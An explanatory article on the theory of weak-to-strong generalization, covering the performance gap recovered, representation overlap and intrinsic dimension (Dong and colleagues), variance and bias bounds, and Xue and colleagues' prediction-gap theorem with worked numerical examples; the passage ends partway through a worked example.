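# Representation overlap and intrinsic dimension as explanations of weak-to-strong gains

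## What is a weak-to-strong gain, and how can two models' features overlap?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model, trained only on a less capable model's labels, to become more accurate than the model that produced them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI described the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study a future problem in which people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check, such as a million lines of intricate code. In their experiments, a small model took the place of the human supervisor and a large model took the place of the system being supervised. The large model usually outperformed its supervisor, for reasons that are not obvious. One family of explanations is based on the models' internal features, specifically how many dimensions each model uses to represent its inputs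 and how much the two sets of dimensions overlap.

### The experiment

The procedure fine-tunes pretrained models on one task in three training runs. Pretrained models have already learned general patterns from a large body of text, and fine-tuning trains them a little further.

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This model is the teacher. Run it on fresh examples and record its predictions, the pseudo-labels.
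2. Fine-tune a large model on the pseudo-labels and nothing else. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for the best the large model can do on the task.

Burns and colleagues score the outcome by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}$$

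Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the strong ceiling 80% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 of the 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, would score 0. When the teacher and ceiling are close, small changes in student accuracy change the PGR a lot. With a teacher at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one percentage point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

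The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a "GPT-2-level" model, meaning a small member of the same family rather than GPT-2 itself. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, an extra loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero for the smallest teachers, though it could pass 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

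### What later experiments found

The basic effect also appears in models that anyone can download. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained Llama 3 8B with Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) as the teacher. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was room to measure it. On four others, the teacher, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. The group was much less successful at improving on plain training. Even the confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on only 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak statistical evidence that it helps at that scale.

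Much of the work since then has tried to clean up the pseudo-labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the method's limits to noise and bias in the teacher's outputs, and reports consistent improvements across model families from a decoding scheme that filters out some of the noise. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a model to predict from the teacher's hidden states which pseudo-labels are correct. Repeating the process along a chain of increasingly large students compounds the gains. The gain can also shrink or fail to appear. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, found such cases on data with misleading regularities, and proposed retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about.

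The highest score comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a small pair of Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat-preference task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents for five further days, reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks the agents had not worked on, but it gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. A server gave the agents a PGR score for every idea they tried, and computing a PGR requires true labels. The 0.97 therefore shows what a search can find when its ideas are scored against true labels. A supervisor of superhuman systems would lack those labels, so the transfer results are a better guide than the 0.97.

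### Why "the student knows more" is not enough

Burns and colleagues explained the gain informally: a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the teacher only has to bring out what is there. A forum essay, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone who reads a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences. That reader cannot reproduce the typos and so absorbs a mostly corrected text. The essay also argues that a strong enough student would eventually learn the typos as well. Over the range that Burns and colleagues tested, however, larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones did.

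Most of the early theory formalized this idea by assuming that the student's features can represent the task and the teacher's either cannot or do so less well. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that this assumption doesn't explain why students also beat their teachers on easy tasks, where the teacher's own features are good enough. In slides for a talk on the paper, also titled *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong (2025) goes further and interprets the 2023 results as showing that gains are largest on the easiest tasks: language classification first, then chess, then reward modelling.

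That ranking is at most suggestive, because the three settings differ in more than difficulty, and a small model's test accuracy doesn't show whether its features or its training data fell short. Dong and colleagues made the point more cleanly with an artificial regression task in which both models' features could represent the answer almost perfectly. The student still beat the teacher, even though its features could represent almost nothing relevant that the teacher's could not. The remaining possibility is that the student made better use of what both models had, and stating that precisely requires some terminology.

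### Features and the linear output layer

A pretrained model turns each input $x$, a photograph for instance, into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x)$. These numbers are the model's features, or its representation of the input. The simplest way to adapt the model to a new task is to freeze everything that computes $\phi(x)$ and train only a linear output layer on top, with one weight per feature:

$$f(x) = \theta_1\phi_1(x) + \theta_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(x)$$

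With features (2, −1) and weights (3, 1), the prediction is 3·2 + 1·(−1) = 5. Training means choosing the weights that minimize the average squared difference between predictions and labels.

Even unlimited data may leave some error, because no choice of weights turns these particular features into the right answers. This remainder is the approximation error:

$$\rho = \min_{\theta}\ \text{average over all inputs of } \big(f(x) - f_*(x)\big)^2$$

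Here $f_*(x)$ is the true answer, free of noise. Dong and colleagues write $\rho_s$ for the strong model and $\rho_w$ for the weak one, and assume that $\rho_s$ is smaller. They call a task easy when both values are small compared with the label noise.

Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, but theorists treat it as linear. As long as the weights stay close to their pretrained values, the output changes roughly in proportion to each weight's movement, and the rates of change act as fixed features (the "kernel regime"). Earlier studies give some support to the assumption that real fine-tuning stays in this regime, but the assumption rules out any gain that comes from the student learning new features during fine-tuning.

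### Bias and variance

Because labels are noisy, a teacher trained again on the same inputs with a fresh draw of label noise would come out slightly different. Suppose the person in one photograph is 40, and two such training runs predict 41 and 45. Their average is 43, which is 3 too high, so the squared bias is 9. Each prediction is 2 away from that average, so the variance is 4. The average squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13, which is 9 + 4. Expected squared error always equals squared bias plus variance. More labels reduce the variance, but they cannot reduce the bias below the level set by the approximation error.

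On an easy task, both models have small bias, and nearly all of the teacher's error is variance. The teacher has fitted some of the noise in its $n$ labels. The student never sees a true label and trains on the teacher's predictions, which contain the noise. A student that beats the teacher must therefore have picked up only part of that noise.

### Subspaces and projection

A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by adding multiples of a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. Projecting a point onto a subspace means moving it to the nearest point in that subspace. For example, projecting (3, 4, 5) onto the floor of a room sets its height to zero, giving (3, 4, 0).

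Least-squares training is a projection too. The labels of $N$ examples can be written as a single point in $N$-dimensional space. The predictions that an output layer can produce on those examples, over all choices of weights, form a subspace, and training finds the point in that subspace nearest to the labels. When the labels are pseudo-labels, the student therefore keeps the part of the teacher's predictions that its own features can reproduce, whether signal or noise, and drops the rest.

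### Intrinsic dimension

How large that subspace is depends on how many directions the features really use. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ keeps track of this. Shift the features so that each averages zero; the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is then the average of $\phi_i(x)\phi_j(x)$ over all inputs. Take a model with two features, the first with variance 1 and the second always exactly twice the first:

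$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model computes two numbers per input, but all its feature vectors lie on one line. The rank of $\Sigma$, the number of independent directions in which the features vary, is 1.

Dong and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension of a model as this rank, $d_s$ for the strong model and $d_w$ for the weak one, and assume that both are far below $d$. The directions span the feature subspaces $V_s$ and $V_w$. Elsewhere, "intrinsic dimension" often means the smallest number of trainable parameters that gets a model close to its full performance on a task. Dong and colleagues use that meaning in their conference slides, where they cite the finding that larger pretrained language models need fewer such parameters. The two definitions can differ because the rank depends only on the inputs, while the parameter count also depends on the labels.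 Real features don't have an exactly low rank, so the values of $d_s$ and $d_w$ for real models depend on a cutoff.

### Overlap

Two models can have the same intrinsic dimension and still use quite different directions. To compare $V_s$ with $V_w$, find the direction in one and the direction in the other that make the smallest possible angle, and note the angle. Then repeat among the directions at right angles to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace runs out. The overlap is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles:

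$$d_{sw} = \cos^2\nu_1 + \cos^2\nu_2 + \dots$$

Dong and colleagues call it the correlation dimension. It is 0 when every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Its maximum is the smaller of $d_s$ and $d_w$, which it reaches when one subspace contains the other.

The floor and a wall of a room are two planes that share the line where they meet. Along that line the angle between them is 0°, so the squared cosine is 1. The remaining directions, one across the floor and one up the wall, are at 90° and contribute 0. The overlap is therefore 1, which matches the intuition that the planes have one dimension in common. If the wall is tilted to 60° from the floor, the shared line still contributes 1, the second pair contributes 0.5² = 0.25, and the overlap rises to 1.25. If the wall represents the teacher's feature subspace and the floor the student's, the discrepancy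 $d_w - d_{sw}$ is 2 - 1.25 = 0.75, which measures the part of the teacher's subspace that the student's does not cover.

In their introduction and an appendix, Dong and colleagues mistakenly write the overlap as a sum of plain cosines. Their formal definition, $\lVert \mathbf{V}_s^\top \mathbf{V}_w \rVert_F^2$, which their theorem uses, is the sum of the squared cosines. It is calculated by multiplying the two matrices of perpendicular unit directions, squaring every entry of the product and adding up the results. The two sums are equal only when every angle is 0° or 90°. For the tilted wall, plain cosines would give 1.5 instead of 1.25.

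In three dimensions, two planes through the same point always share at least a line, so their overlap is at least 1. In four or more dimensions, they can have no overlap. Subspaces of dimension $d_s$ and $d_w$, drawn at random from $d$ dimensions, have an average overlap of $d_s d_w/d$. For 100 and 200 directions out of 20,000, the sizes in the artificial task above, the average is 1. This all assumes that both models' features lie in one common space. Real models with feature lists of different lengths do not automatically have such a space.

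Two models can have little overlap even when both use features that suit the task. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing the make of a car from a photograph. The student may rely on the logo, which takes few dimensions, and the teacher on the shape of the bodywork, which takes many. Either is enough to identify the car. If the teacher learns an error from noisy labels, that error is about bodywork. To a student that relies on logos, it resembles random label noise, which mostly averages out over many pseudo-labels. But errors in directions that both models use pass directly to the student.

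## When does the gain appear, and when is direct training better?

A student that beats its teacher may still be a waste of effort. Anyone who has $n$ true labels for training a teacher could fine-tune the strong model on those labels directly, in one training run instead of two. The result of that single run is the strong baseline. It differs from the strong ceiling, which gets true labels for all the data. Dong and colleagues compare the baseline with the student through the outperforming ratio, or OPR:

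$$\text{OPR} = \frac{\text{strong baseline's error}}{\text{student's error}}$$

Error here means the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the noise-free answers. At an OPR of 2, the student's error is half the baseline's. When the OPR is below 1, direct training is more accurate and cheaper.

PGR and OPR can disagree. Take a strong model with $d_s = 100$, a weak model with $d_w = 200$, label noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and $n = 401$ true labels, and suppose that both models' features suit the task so well that all error is variance. With normally distributed features, the teacher's variance is $\sigma^2 d_w/(n-d_w-1)$, which comes to 0.01. The strong baseline fits half as many dimensions to the same labels, so its variance is only $\sigma^2 d_s/(n-d_s-1)$, or 0.0033. The variance theorem, the main result of Dong and colleagues, gives the student's variance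 as $\sigma^2 D/(n-d_w-1)$, where

$$D = d_{sw} + (d_w - d_{sw})\frac{d_s}{N}$$

is the number of dimensions' worth of teacher noise that the student keeps. The student copies the noise in the shared directions in full. Noise in the teacher's other $d_w - d_{sw}$ directions looks like random label noise to the student, and fitting $d_s$ weights to $N$ pseudo-labels keeps only a share $d_s/N$ of it. With unlimited pseudo-labels, $D$ therefore falls to the overlap $d_{sw}$ and no further.

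At an overlap of 10, the student's variance can therefore drop to 0.0005, for an OPR of 6.7, and the student needs only about 340 pseudo-labels to outperform direct training. At an overlap of 90, its variance stays above 0.0045 however many pseudo-labels it gets. The OPR is then at most 0.74, so direct training is better, even though the PGR approaches 0.55, which means the student closes more than half of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

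### The two bounds

When the approximation errors are negligible compared with the label noise, Dong and colleagues obtain these lower bounds:

$$\text{PGR} \ge 1 - \frac{D}{d_w}, \qquad \text{OPR} \ge \frac{n-d_w-1}{n}\cdot\frac{d_s}{D}$$

For PGR, the numerator is the teacher's error minus the student's. Setting the ceiling's error to zero makes the denominator larger, so the result is a lower bound on the true PGR. The factor $\sigma^2/(n-d_w-1)$ appears in both the teacher's and the student's variance and cancels. For OPR, the exact ratio of the two variances has $n-d_s-1$ where the bound has $n$, so the bound is somewhat pessimistic. In the example at overlap 10, the bound is 5.0 and the exact value is 6.7.

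Both bounds improve as the overlap shrinks and as $N$ grows. But once $N$ passes $(d_w/d_{sw} - 1)\,d_s$, which is 1,900 at overlap 10, most of $D$ is overlap, and more pseudo-labels can't reduce that part. Larger $n$ improves only the OPR bound, because a teacher with 200 dimensions needs well over 200 labels before its noise becomes tolerable. Dong and colleagues write that larger $n$ improves both bounds, but $n$ does not appear in the PGR bound.

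With perfect features and unlimited pseudo-labels, the student beats the baseline whenever

$$d_{sw} < d_s\,\frac{n-d_w-1}{n-d_s-1}$$

The threshold is 67 at 401 labels and approaches 100 as $n$ grows. A student with an overlap of 90 would outperform the baseline with more than 1,101 labels. Its OPR could not exceed 100/90, or 1.11, and slightly imperfect features are enough to eliminate a lead that small.

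### Why more true labels can lower the score

Real features always leave some approximation error. Suppose $\rho_s = 0.0001$ and $\rho_w = 0.0002$, with the same noise as before, an overlap of 10 and unlimited pseudo-labels. The part of the true answer that the weak features cannot represent acts on the teacher like extra label noise, so the teacher's bias is $\rho_w\big(1 + d_w/(n-d_w-1)\big)$. The student's bias is at most the teacher's plus $\rho_s$. The formulas give the following errors, where the student's error is its worst case and the two scores are their guaranteed minimums.

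| True labels $n$ | Teacher | Student (at most) | Strong baseline | PGR (at least) | OPR (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 0.2042 | 0.0143 | 0.0093 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 401 | 0.0104 | 0.0010 | 0.0035 | 0.90 | 3.5 |
| 2,201 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 10,201 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Every model improves down the table, but the guaranteed PGR falls. The student reliably removes most of the teacher's variance but isn't guaranteed to remove any of its bias. At 401 labels, nearly all of the teacher's error is variance. By 10,201 labels, the variance has shrunk so much that bias makes up half of the remaining error, so the guaranteed PGR is much lower.

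The PGR bound is highest at the smallest number of labels the formulas allow, which is 202 here because $n$ must exceed $d_w + 1$. With that few labels, the teacher's variance is 2 even though the theory assumes true answers between −1 and 1, so the teacher is useless. A high PGR alone therefore doesn't show that the student is good.

The OPR bound rises and then falls. With 211 labels, the teacher has barely more labels than dimensions. Its noise is so large that even the twentieth that the student keeps does more damage than the baseline's own noise. With 10,201 labels, noise hardly matters to anyone. The baseline's remaining error comes mostly from its own features, while the student may still carry errors from the teacher's inferior ones. Dong and colleagues calculate that their bound peaks at

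$$n - d_w - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(d_w+1)\,(D + d_w\rho_w/\sigma^2)}{(\rho_w+\rho_s)/\sigma^2}}$$

which is about 306 with these numbers, or roughly 507 true labels. Smaller approximation errors move the peak to larger $n$, and with none at all the bound keeps rising. Dong and colleagues note that Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall on some language tasks. A peak in a lower bound does not prove a peak in the OPR itself, so the question needs an experiment.

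### The synthetic experiment

Dong and colleagues set the overlap exactly in an artificial regression task. Each input is a list of 20,000 independent, normally distributed numbers. The true answer is a weighted sum of the first 300, with a factor of $1/\sqrt{i}$ on the $i$-th number that makes later ones count for less. The strong model uses the first 100 numbers as its features, and the weak model uses a block of 200 consecutive numbers. Sliding the block along the list changes how many features the two models share. The block covers positions 91 to 290 for an overlap of 10, 51 to 250 for an overlap of 50, and 11 to 210 for an overlap of 90. They ran the experiment 40 times to measure the spread of the results.

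With noise of variance 0.01, the errors followed the theoretical curves closely. At an overlap of 10, the student beat both the teacher and the strong baseline for moderate $n$ and large enough $N$, but the baseline overtook it as $n$ grew further. At an overlap of 90, the student beat the teacher but not the baseline. PGR and OPR were higher at lower overlaps across the three tested. More pseudo-labels generally raised both scores, while more true labels could lower them.

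When Dong and colleagues then cut the noise variance to 0.0004, about as large as the two approximation errors together, the student could fail to beat even its teacher. They conclude that variance reduction is a key advantage of training on pseudo-labels. The student reduces variance by dropping whatever its own features cannot reproduce, including correct parts of the teacher's predictions. This helps overall when labels are noisy, but with cleaner labels the student can lose more signal than noise.

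### How small can the overlap be?

Dong and colleagues also analyse the case where the overlap is exactly zero, in which the student's variance vanishes as $N$ grows and the PGR bound approaches 1. But their definitions rule this case out if both models can represent a nonzero target exactly, a consequence they do not discuss.

In this set-up, the true answer and both models' features are all linear functions of one common random vector, so the true answer corresponds to a single direction in the common space. If the weak and strong features can each represent the true answer exactly, that direction lies in both $V_w$ and $V_s$. The two subspaces then share at least one direction, at an angle of 0°, so the overlap is at least 1. In the car example, if a logo and a body shape both identify the make perfectly, they always indicate the same make, so they cannot be uncorrelated.

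Slightly imperfect features change little. If each model misses 1% of the variance of the true answers, the overlap is still at least 0.96. For it to reach zero, the two models must capture entirely separate parts of the signal, so their captured shares can add up to at most 100%. In symbols, zero overlap requires

$$\rho_s + \rho_w \ \ge\ \text{variance of the true answers}$$

The minimum overlap hardly affects the size of the gain, since one shared dimension out of 200 still allows a PGR bound of 0.995. But it does change what "negligible approximation error" can mean. Dong and colleagues measure $\rho_s$ and $\rho_w$ against the label noise. At zero overlap, both can be negligible only if the entire signal is negligible compared with the noise, which is nearly the case in their synthetic task.

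### How much signal did the synthetic task contain?

Dong and colleagues describe the vector of weights behind the true answers as a random unit vector with 20,000 entries. If all directions are equally likely, each squared entry averages 1/20,000. The variance of the true answers is then, on average,

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{300}\right) \approx 0.0003$$

The published figures support this reading, which puts the sum of the two approximation errors at about 0.0003 for an overlap of 10, consistent with the reported limit of 0.0004. With a unit vector spread over only the 300 active entries, the sum would be about 0.02.

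The noise variance of 0.01 was roughly 32 times the signal variance. At an overlap of 10, the weak features covered numbers 91 to 290, which carry only 19% of the signal, while the strong features captured 83%. Both sets of features had approximation errors that were tiny next to the noise, but the teacher's features were still poor for the task by ordinary standards, and the student's were much better. The experiment therefore cannot show that a student beats a teacher whose features were already good enough.

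Nor did the student get much use from its better features. With unlimited pseudo-labels it learns only in the directions it shares with the teacher, numbers 91 to 100, and these carry less than 2% of the signal. Its predictions are close to zero, plus some leftover noise. A useful comparison is thus a model that ignores its input and always predicts zero, whose error equals the variance of the true answers. For 401 true labels and unlimited pseudo-labels, the published set-up implies these average errors:

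| Model | Overlap 10 | Overlap 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.0105 | 0.0103 |
| Student | 0.0008 | 0.0048 |
| Strong baseline | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| Always predict zero | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Always predicting zero beats every trained model in the table. At an overlap of 10, it would score a PGR of 0.98 and an OPR of about 11, compared with 0.93 and 4.1 for the student. The strong baseline would need about 4,000 true labels to do better than always predicting zero, and the student would need almost 20,000.

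The theorem is unaffected, because the variance formula does not involve the target. If the true answer lay along one of the ten shared directions, both models could represent it exactly and the student would inherit just as little noise. The measured errors match the theoretical curves, which is good evidence that the noise calculation is right. But in this experiment ignoring the teacher would have worked even better, so the high PGR and OPR at low overlap are much weaker evidence that a student can learn a task well from a noisy teacher.

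### When the student's features contain the teacher's

If the stronger model represents everything the weaker model does and more, as people often imagine, $V_s$ contains $V_w$. The overlap then equals $d_w$, so $D$ does too, and the student's variance equals the teacher's. This follows from the formula of Dong and colleagues, although they do not single the case out.

The student's output layer can compute any function that the teacher's can. Given enough pseudo-labels and no restriction on the student's weights, least squares therefore copies the teacher exactly, with the same variance and bias, so the PGR is 0.

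The student may still beat the strong baseline. If we swap the dimensions of the first example, so that $d_w = 100$ and $d_s = 200$, and keep the 401 labels, teacher and student both have a variance of 0.0033 and the baseline has 0.01, for an OPR of 3. The advantage comes entirely from the teacher's smaller set of features, so the teacher itself would do just as well, and any improvement over the teacher needs a different cause.

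### Regularisation and early stopping

One such cause is regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, to the training error. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, which lowers variance and raises bias. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher and a student with identical features, a special case of containment, and gives each its own ridge penalty.

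For a true weight vector of average squared length 1, the teacher's best penalty is $\lambda_t^* = \sigma^2 d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, the student cannot do better than the teacher. If it is below, the teacher has fitted too much noise, and the student's own penalty can reduce that noise. In that case, if there are more pseudo-labels than features, any small enough student penalty gives a gain. If there are fewer, training the student loses some information, and a gain also requires a further condition on noise, sample sizes and the teacher's penalty, as well as a student penalty within a certain range. In this account, the student corrects a badly tuned teacher, so tuning the teacher properly would remove the gain.

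A penalty that reflects knowledge of the task can help the student more. Moniri and Hassani also gave the student a weaker penalty along one direction, which represented something the student had learned in pretraining. The student beat even an optimally tuned teacher only when that direction was close enough to the true one. Here the student has information that the teacher lacks, even though both can represent exactly the same functions.

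Dong and colleagues also extend their analysis to ridge regression, and again find that the bound on the student's variance is lower when the features are less similar. They bound only the student's error, not that of a ridge-trained teacher, so the extension does not establish when the student outperforms the teacher.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. Gradient descent first fits the directions in which the features vary most, so a student that stops early never closely fits the rest of the teacher's predictions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student has many more units than the teacher. The teacher trains on the whole population, so all of its error comes from having too few units. A student that stops at the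 right time still outperforms the teacher, but one that trains for too long reproduces the teacher's errors and loses the gain. The variance theorem cannot explain this gain because the teacher's predictions contain no label noise for the student to remove.

The improvement can be large. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* reports that when both models have ridge penalties, the improvement can change the scaling law of the test error, which describes how error falls as resources grow. Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit. On a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, the student's error is at least on the order of the teacher's error squared. This holds for a broad class of learning rules and any pair of feature spaces, even if the student has better pretrained features. A teacher with an error of 0.1 might therefore produce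 a student with an error near 0.01, but a teacher that barely improves on predicting zero cannot produce a good student.

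## Which of the teacher's mistakes does the student copy?

A teacher makes some mistakes because of noisy labels and others because of its approximation error, and additional true labels do not remove the latter. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out which of these latter mistakes the student copies. As before, both models train a linear output layer on fixed features, here with a ridge penalty. The student copies the part of the teacher's error that the student's own most important features can express, and drops the rest even if it has fitted every pseudo-label almost exactly.

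### The prediction gap

Xue and colleagues compare the student with a strong ceiling that trains on the true labels of the same $N$ examples. The prediction gap, or PredGap, is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions:

$$\text{PredGap} = \text{average over new inputs of } \big(\text{student}(x) - \text{ceiling}(x)\big)^2$$

This is the student's distance from the ceiling, but we usually want to know its distance from the truth. The two are almost the same if the ceiling is nearly perfect. Xue and colleagues think this is plausible for a superhuman model, which might get everything right if someone could supply the true labels.

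For an imperfect ceiling, the errors simply add up if the penalty is small and the important features have comparable variances in all directions:

$$\text{student's error} \approx \text{PredGap} + \text{ceiling's error}$$

The ceiling is fitted by least squares, so its error is perpendicular to everything the output layer can produce. That includes the difference between the student and the ceiling. By Pythagoras' theorem, the student's squared error is therefore the ceiling's squared error plus the squared distance between student and ceiling.

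Without those conditions, only the triangle inequality is guaranteed to hold, so the square root of the student's error is at most the sum of the square roots of PredGap and the ceiling error. If PredGap is 0.09 and the ceiling error is 0.04, the Pythagorean formula gives a student error of 0.13, but the triangle inequality allows anything from (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 to (0.3 + 0.2)² = 0.25. At the low end, the student would be more accurate than the ceiling model.

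### Principal features and the remainder

A model can only learn reliably from directions in feature space that its training examples represent well. Xue and colleagues therefore split the features into two parts. The first, the principal representation, consists of directions along which the features' covariance and their correlation with the labels are nearly the same in the training examples as over all possible inputs. This must hold for both the teacher's $n$ examples and the student's $N$. Whatever an output layer learns from the principal features then also holds on new inputs.

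The remainder must meet three conditions. Its variance over all inputs must be small in every direction. Within a training set, the remainders of different examples must be either very small or both nearly perpendicular to one another and about equally long. The remainders of the teacher's training examples must have little in common with those of the student's training examples. The theory also assumes that features and labels have reasonable magnitudes.

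The simplest case has no remainder. Xue and colleagues show that this happens when feature vectors have limited length and a low intrinsic dimension compared with the number of examples. They define intrinsic dimension differently from Dong and colleagues, as the total variance divided by the variance in the largest direction. Features with variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 along four perpendicular directions have rank 4 but an intrinsic dimension of 8/4 = 2. The condition can hold even with more features than examples, as long as most of the variance lies in a few directions.

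In the second case, the model is heavily overparameterised, with far more features than training examples. A few features have variance 1, and a huge number of faint ones share a limited total variance. The number of examples must be much larger than the square of the number of strong features, and the total number of features must be much larger than the square of the number of examples. For example, there might be 10 strong features, 1,000 pseudo-labelled examples and 10 million faint features whose variances add up to 10. Each example's remainder then has a squared length of about 10, but the inner product of two examples' remainders is typically about 0.003, so each training example has, in effect, its own direction.

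An output layer can use these directions to memorise labels. Suppose the strong features leave the prediction for one training example 0.5 too low. Adding weight along that example's remainder raises its prediction by 0.5 and hardly affects the predictions for the other 999. The layer can correct every example this way, so the model can fit any set of labels. But a new input's remainder is nearly perpendicular to all the others. If each of the 1,000 corrections is about 0.5, together they typically change the prediction on a new input by only 0.005.

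### Kernel matrices and scaled projections

A model's kernel matrix on $N$ examples is an $N \times N$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the feature vectors for examples $i$ and $j$. Its size doesn't depend on the number of features, so we can use it to compare a model with 500 features to one with 5,000. Xue and colleagues use the principal kernel, which they compute from the principal features only.

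For three examples and a single principal feature with values 1, 2 and −1, the principal kernel is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 4 & -2 \\ -1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every column of the kernel is a multiple of (1, 2, −1). An output layer on this feature has only one weight, so its predictions on these examples must also be multiples of (1, 2, −1). With more features, the kernel's columns likewise span all the patterns of predictions the model can produce on those examples.

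If the true labels are (2, 3, −1), least squares without a penalty picks the nearest multiple of the pattern, which is (1.5, 3, −1.5). Regularisation shrinks this further. The full operation is

$$P = \frac{K}{N}\left(\frac{K}{N} + (\beta + \gamma)\,I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\beta$ is the ridge penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. The other term, $\gamma$, is the squared length of one example's remainder divided by the number of training examples, so it is 10/1,000 = 0.01 in the overparameterised case above. The faint features do some of the fitting that the principal features would otherwise do, which has the same effect as a larger penalty.

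For a single feature, $P$ projects the labels onto the feature's pattern and multiplies the result by $s/(s+\beta+\gamma)$, where $s$ is the feature's average square. In the example, $s$ is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. With $\beta + \gamma = 0.5$, the factor is 0.8 and the fitted values are (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). The residual is $(I - P)$ times the labels, or (0.8, 0.6, 0.2). With several features, $P$ scales each independent pattern by its own factor, which leaves strong patterns almost unchanged and nearly removes weak ones.

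The teacher has a scaled projection $P_w$ and the student has $P_s$, each with its own penalty and remainder. Both matrices describe patterns on the student's $N$ training inputs.

### The theorem

The main result of Xue and colleagues is

$$\text{PredGap} \approx \big\lVert P_s\,(I - P_w)\,y \big\rVert^2$$

The vector $y$ contains the true labels of the $N$ examples, each divided by $\sqrt{N}$ so that the vector's squared length is the average squared label. The double bars with the exponent mean squared length.

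The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the true labels. Applying $I - P_w$ removes the part of the labels that the teacher's principal features can express, which leaves approximately the teacher's error on the student's training examples. The teacher trained on other examples, but this makes little difference because the principal features have nearly the same statistics in both samples. Applying $P_s$ then keeps the part of that error that the student's principal features can express.

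The proof relies on ridge regression being linear in the labels. If two models train on the same inputs with the same penalty but different labels, the difference between their predictions equals the predictions of a third model trained on the difference between the labels. The student and the ceiling are two such models, and their labels differ by exactly the teacher's errors. PredGap is therefore the average squared prediction of a strong model trained to predict the teacher's errors. On new inputs, that model's predictions reflect only what it learned through its principal features.

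When the student's principal features contain the teacher's and the penalties are negligible, PredGap equals the teacher's error minus the ceiling's, so PGR is again 0.

A small PredGap doesn't always mean that the student has improved on its teacher. If the two models have identical principal features and negligible penalties, $P_s(I-P_w)$ is close to zero, so the student matches the ceiling, but the teacher does too. To tell whether the student improved, we also need the errors of the teacher and the ceiling.

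The theorem holds with high probability, up to a term that vanishes as the samples grow. Xue and colleagues don't calculate how large this term is for a given number of labels, so the formula is not informative when the errors are tiny. The effect of label noise is also part of the vanishing term, because the noise averages out in the principal directions and what a model memorises through the remainder has almost no effect on new inputs. The theorem therefore tracks errors from bias, whereas Dong and colleagues track variance. The true labels enter the formula only through $y$, so Xue and colleagues can derive a label-free metric from the other two factors.

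### A worked example

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a task in which each model has one principal feature. The label $y$ is now a single random number, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model's principal feature is the label itself. The weak model's is a mixture of the label and independent noise $\zeta$, also of variance 1:

$$q = \sqrt{\eta}\;y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\;\zeta$$

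The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the feature's variance that comes from the label. All other features of both models are faint random noise, as in the overparameterised case, and the penalties are even smaller.

Given enough true labels, the teacher learns the weight $\sqrt{\eta}$ for its feature, which is the average of $q$ times $y$. It therefore predicts

$$\sqrt{\eta}\;q = \eta\,y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\;\zeta$$

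At $\eta = 0.6$, this is $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Subtracting it from the truth leaves an error of $0.4y - 0.49\zeta$. Since $y$ and $\zeta$ are independent, the mean squared error is the sum of the two terms' mean squares, $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$.

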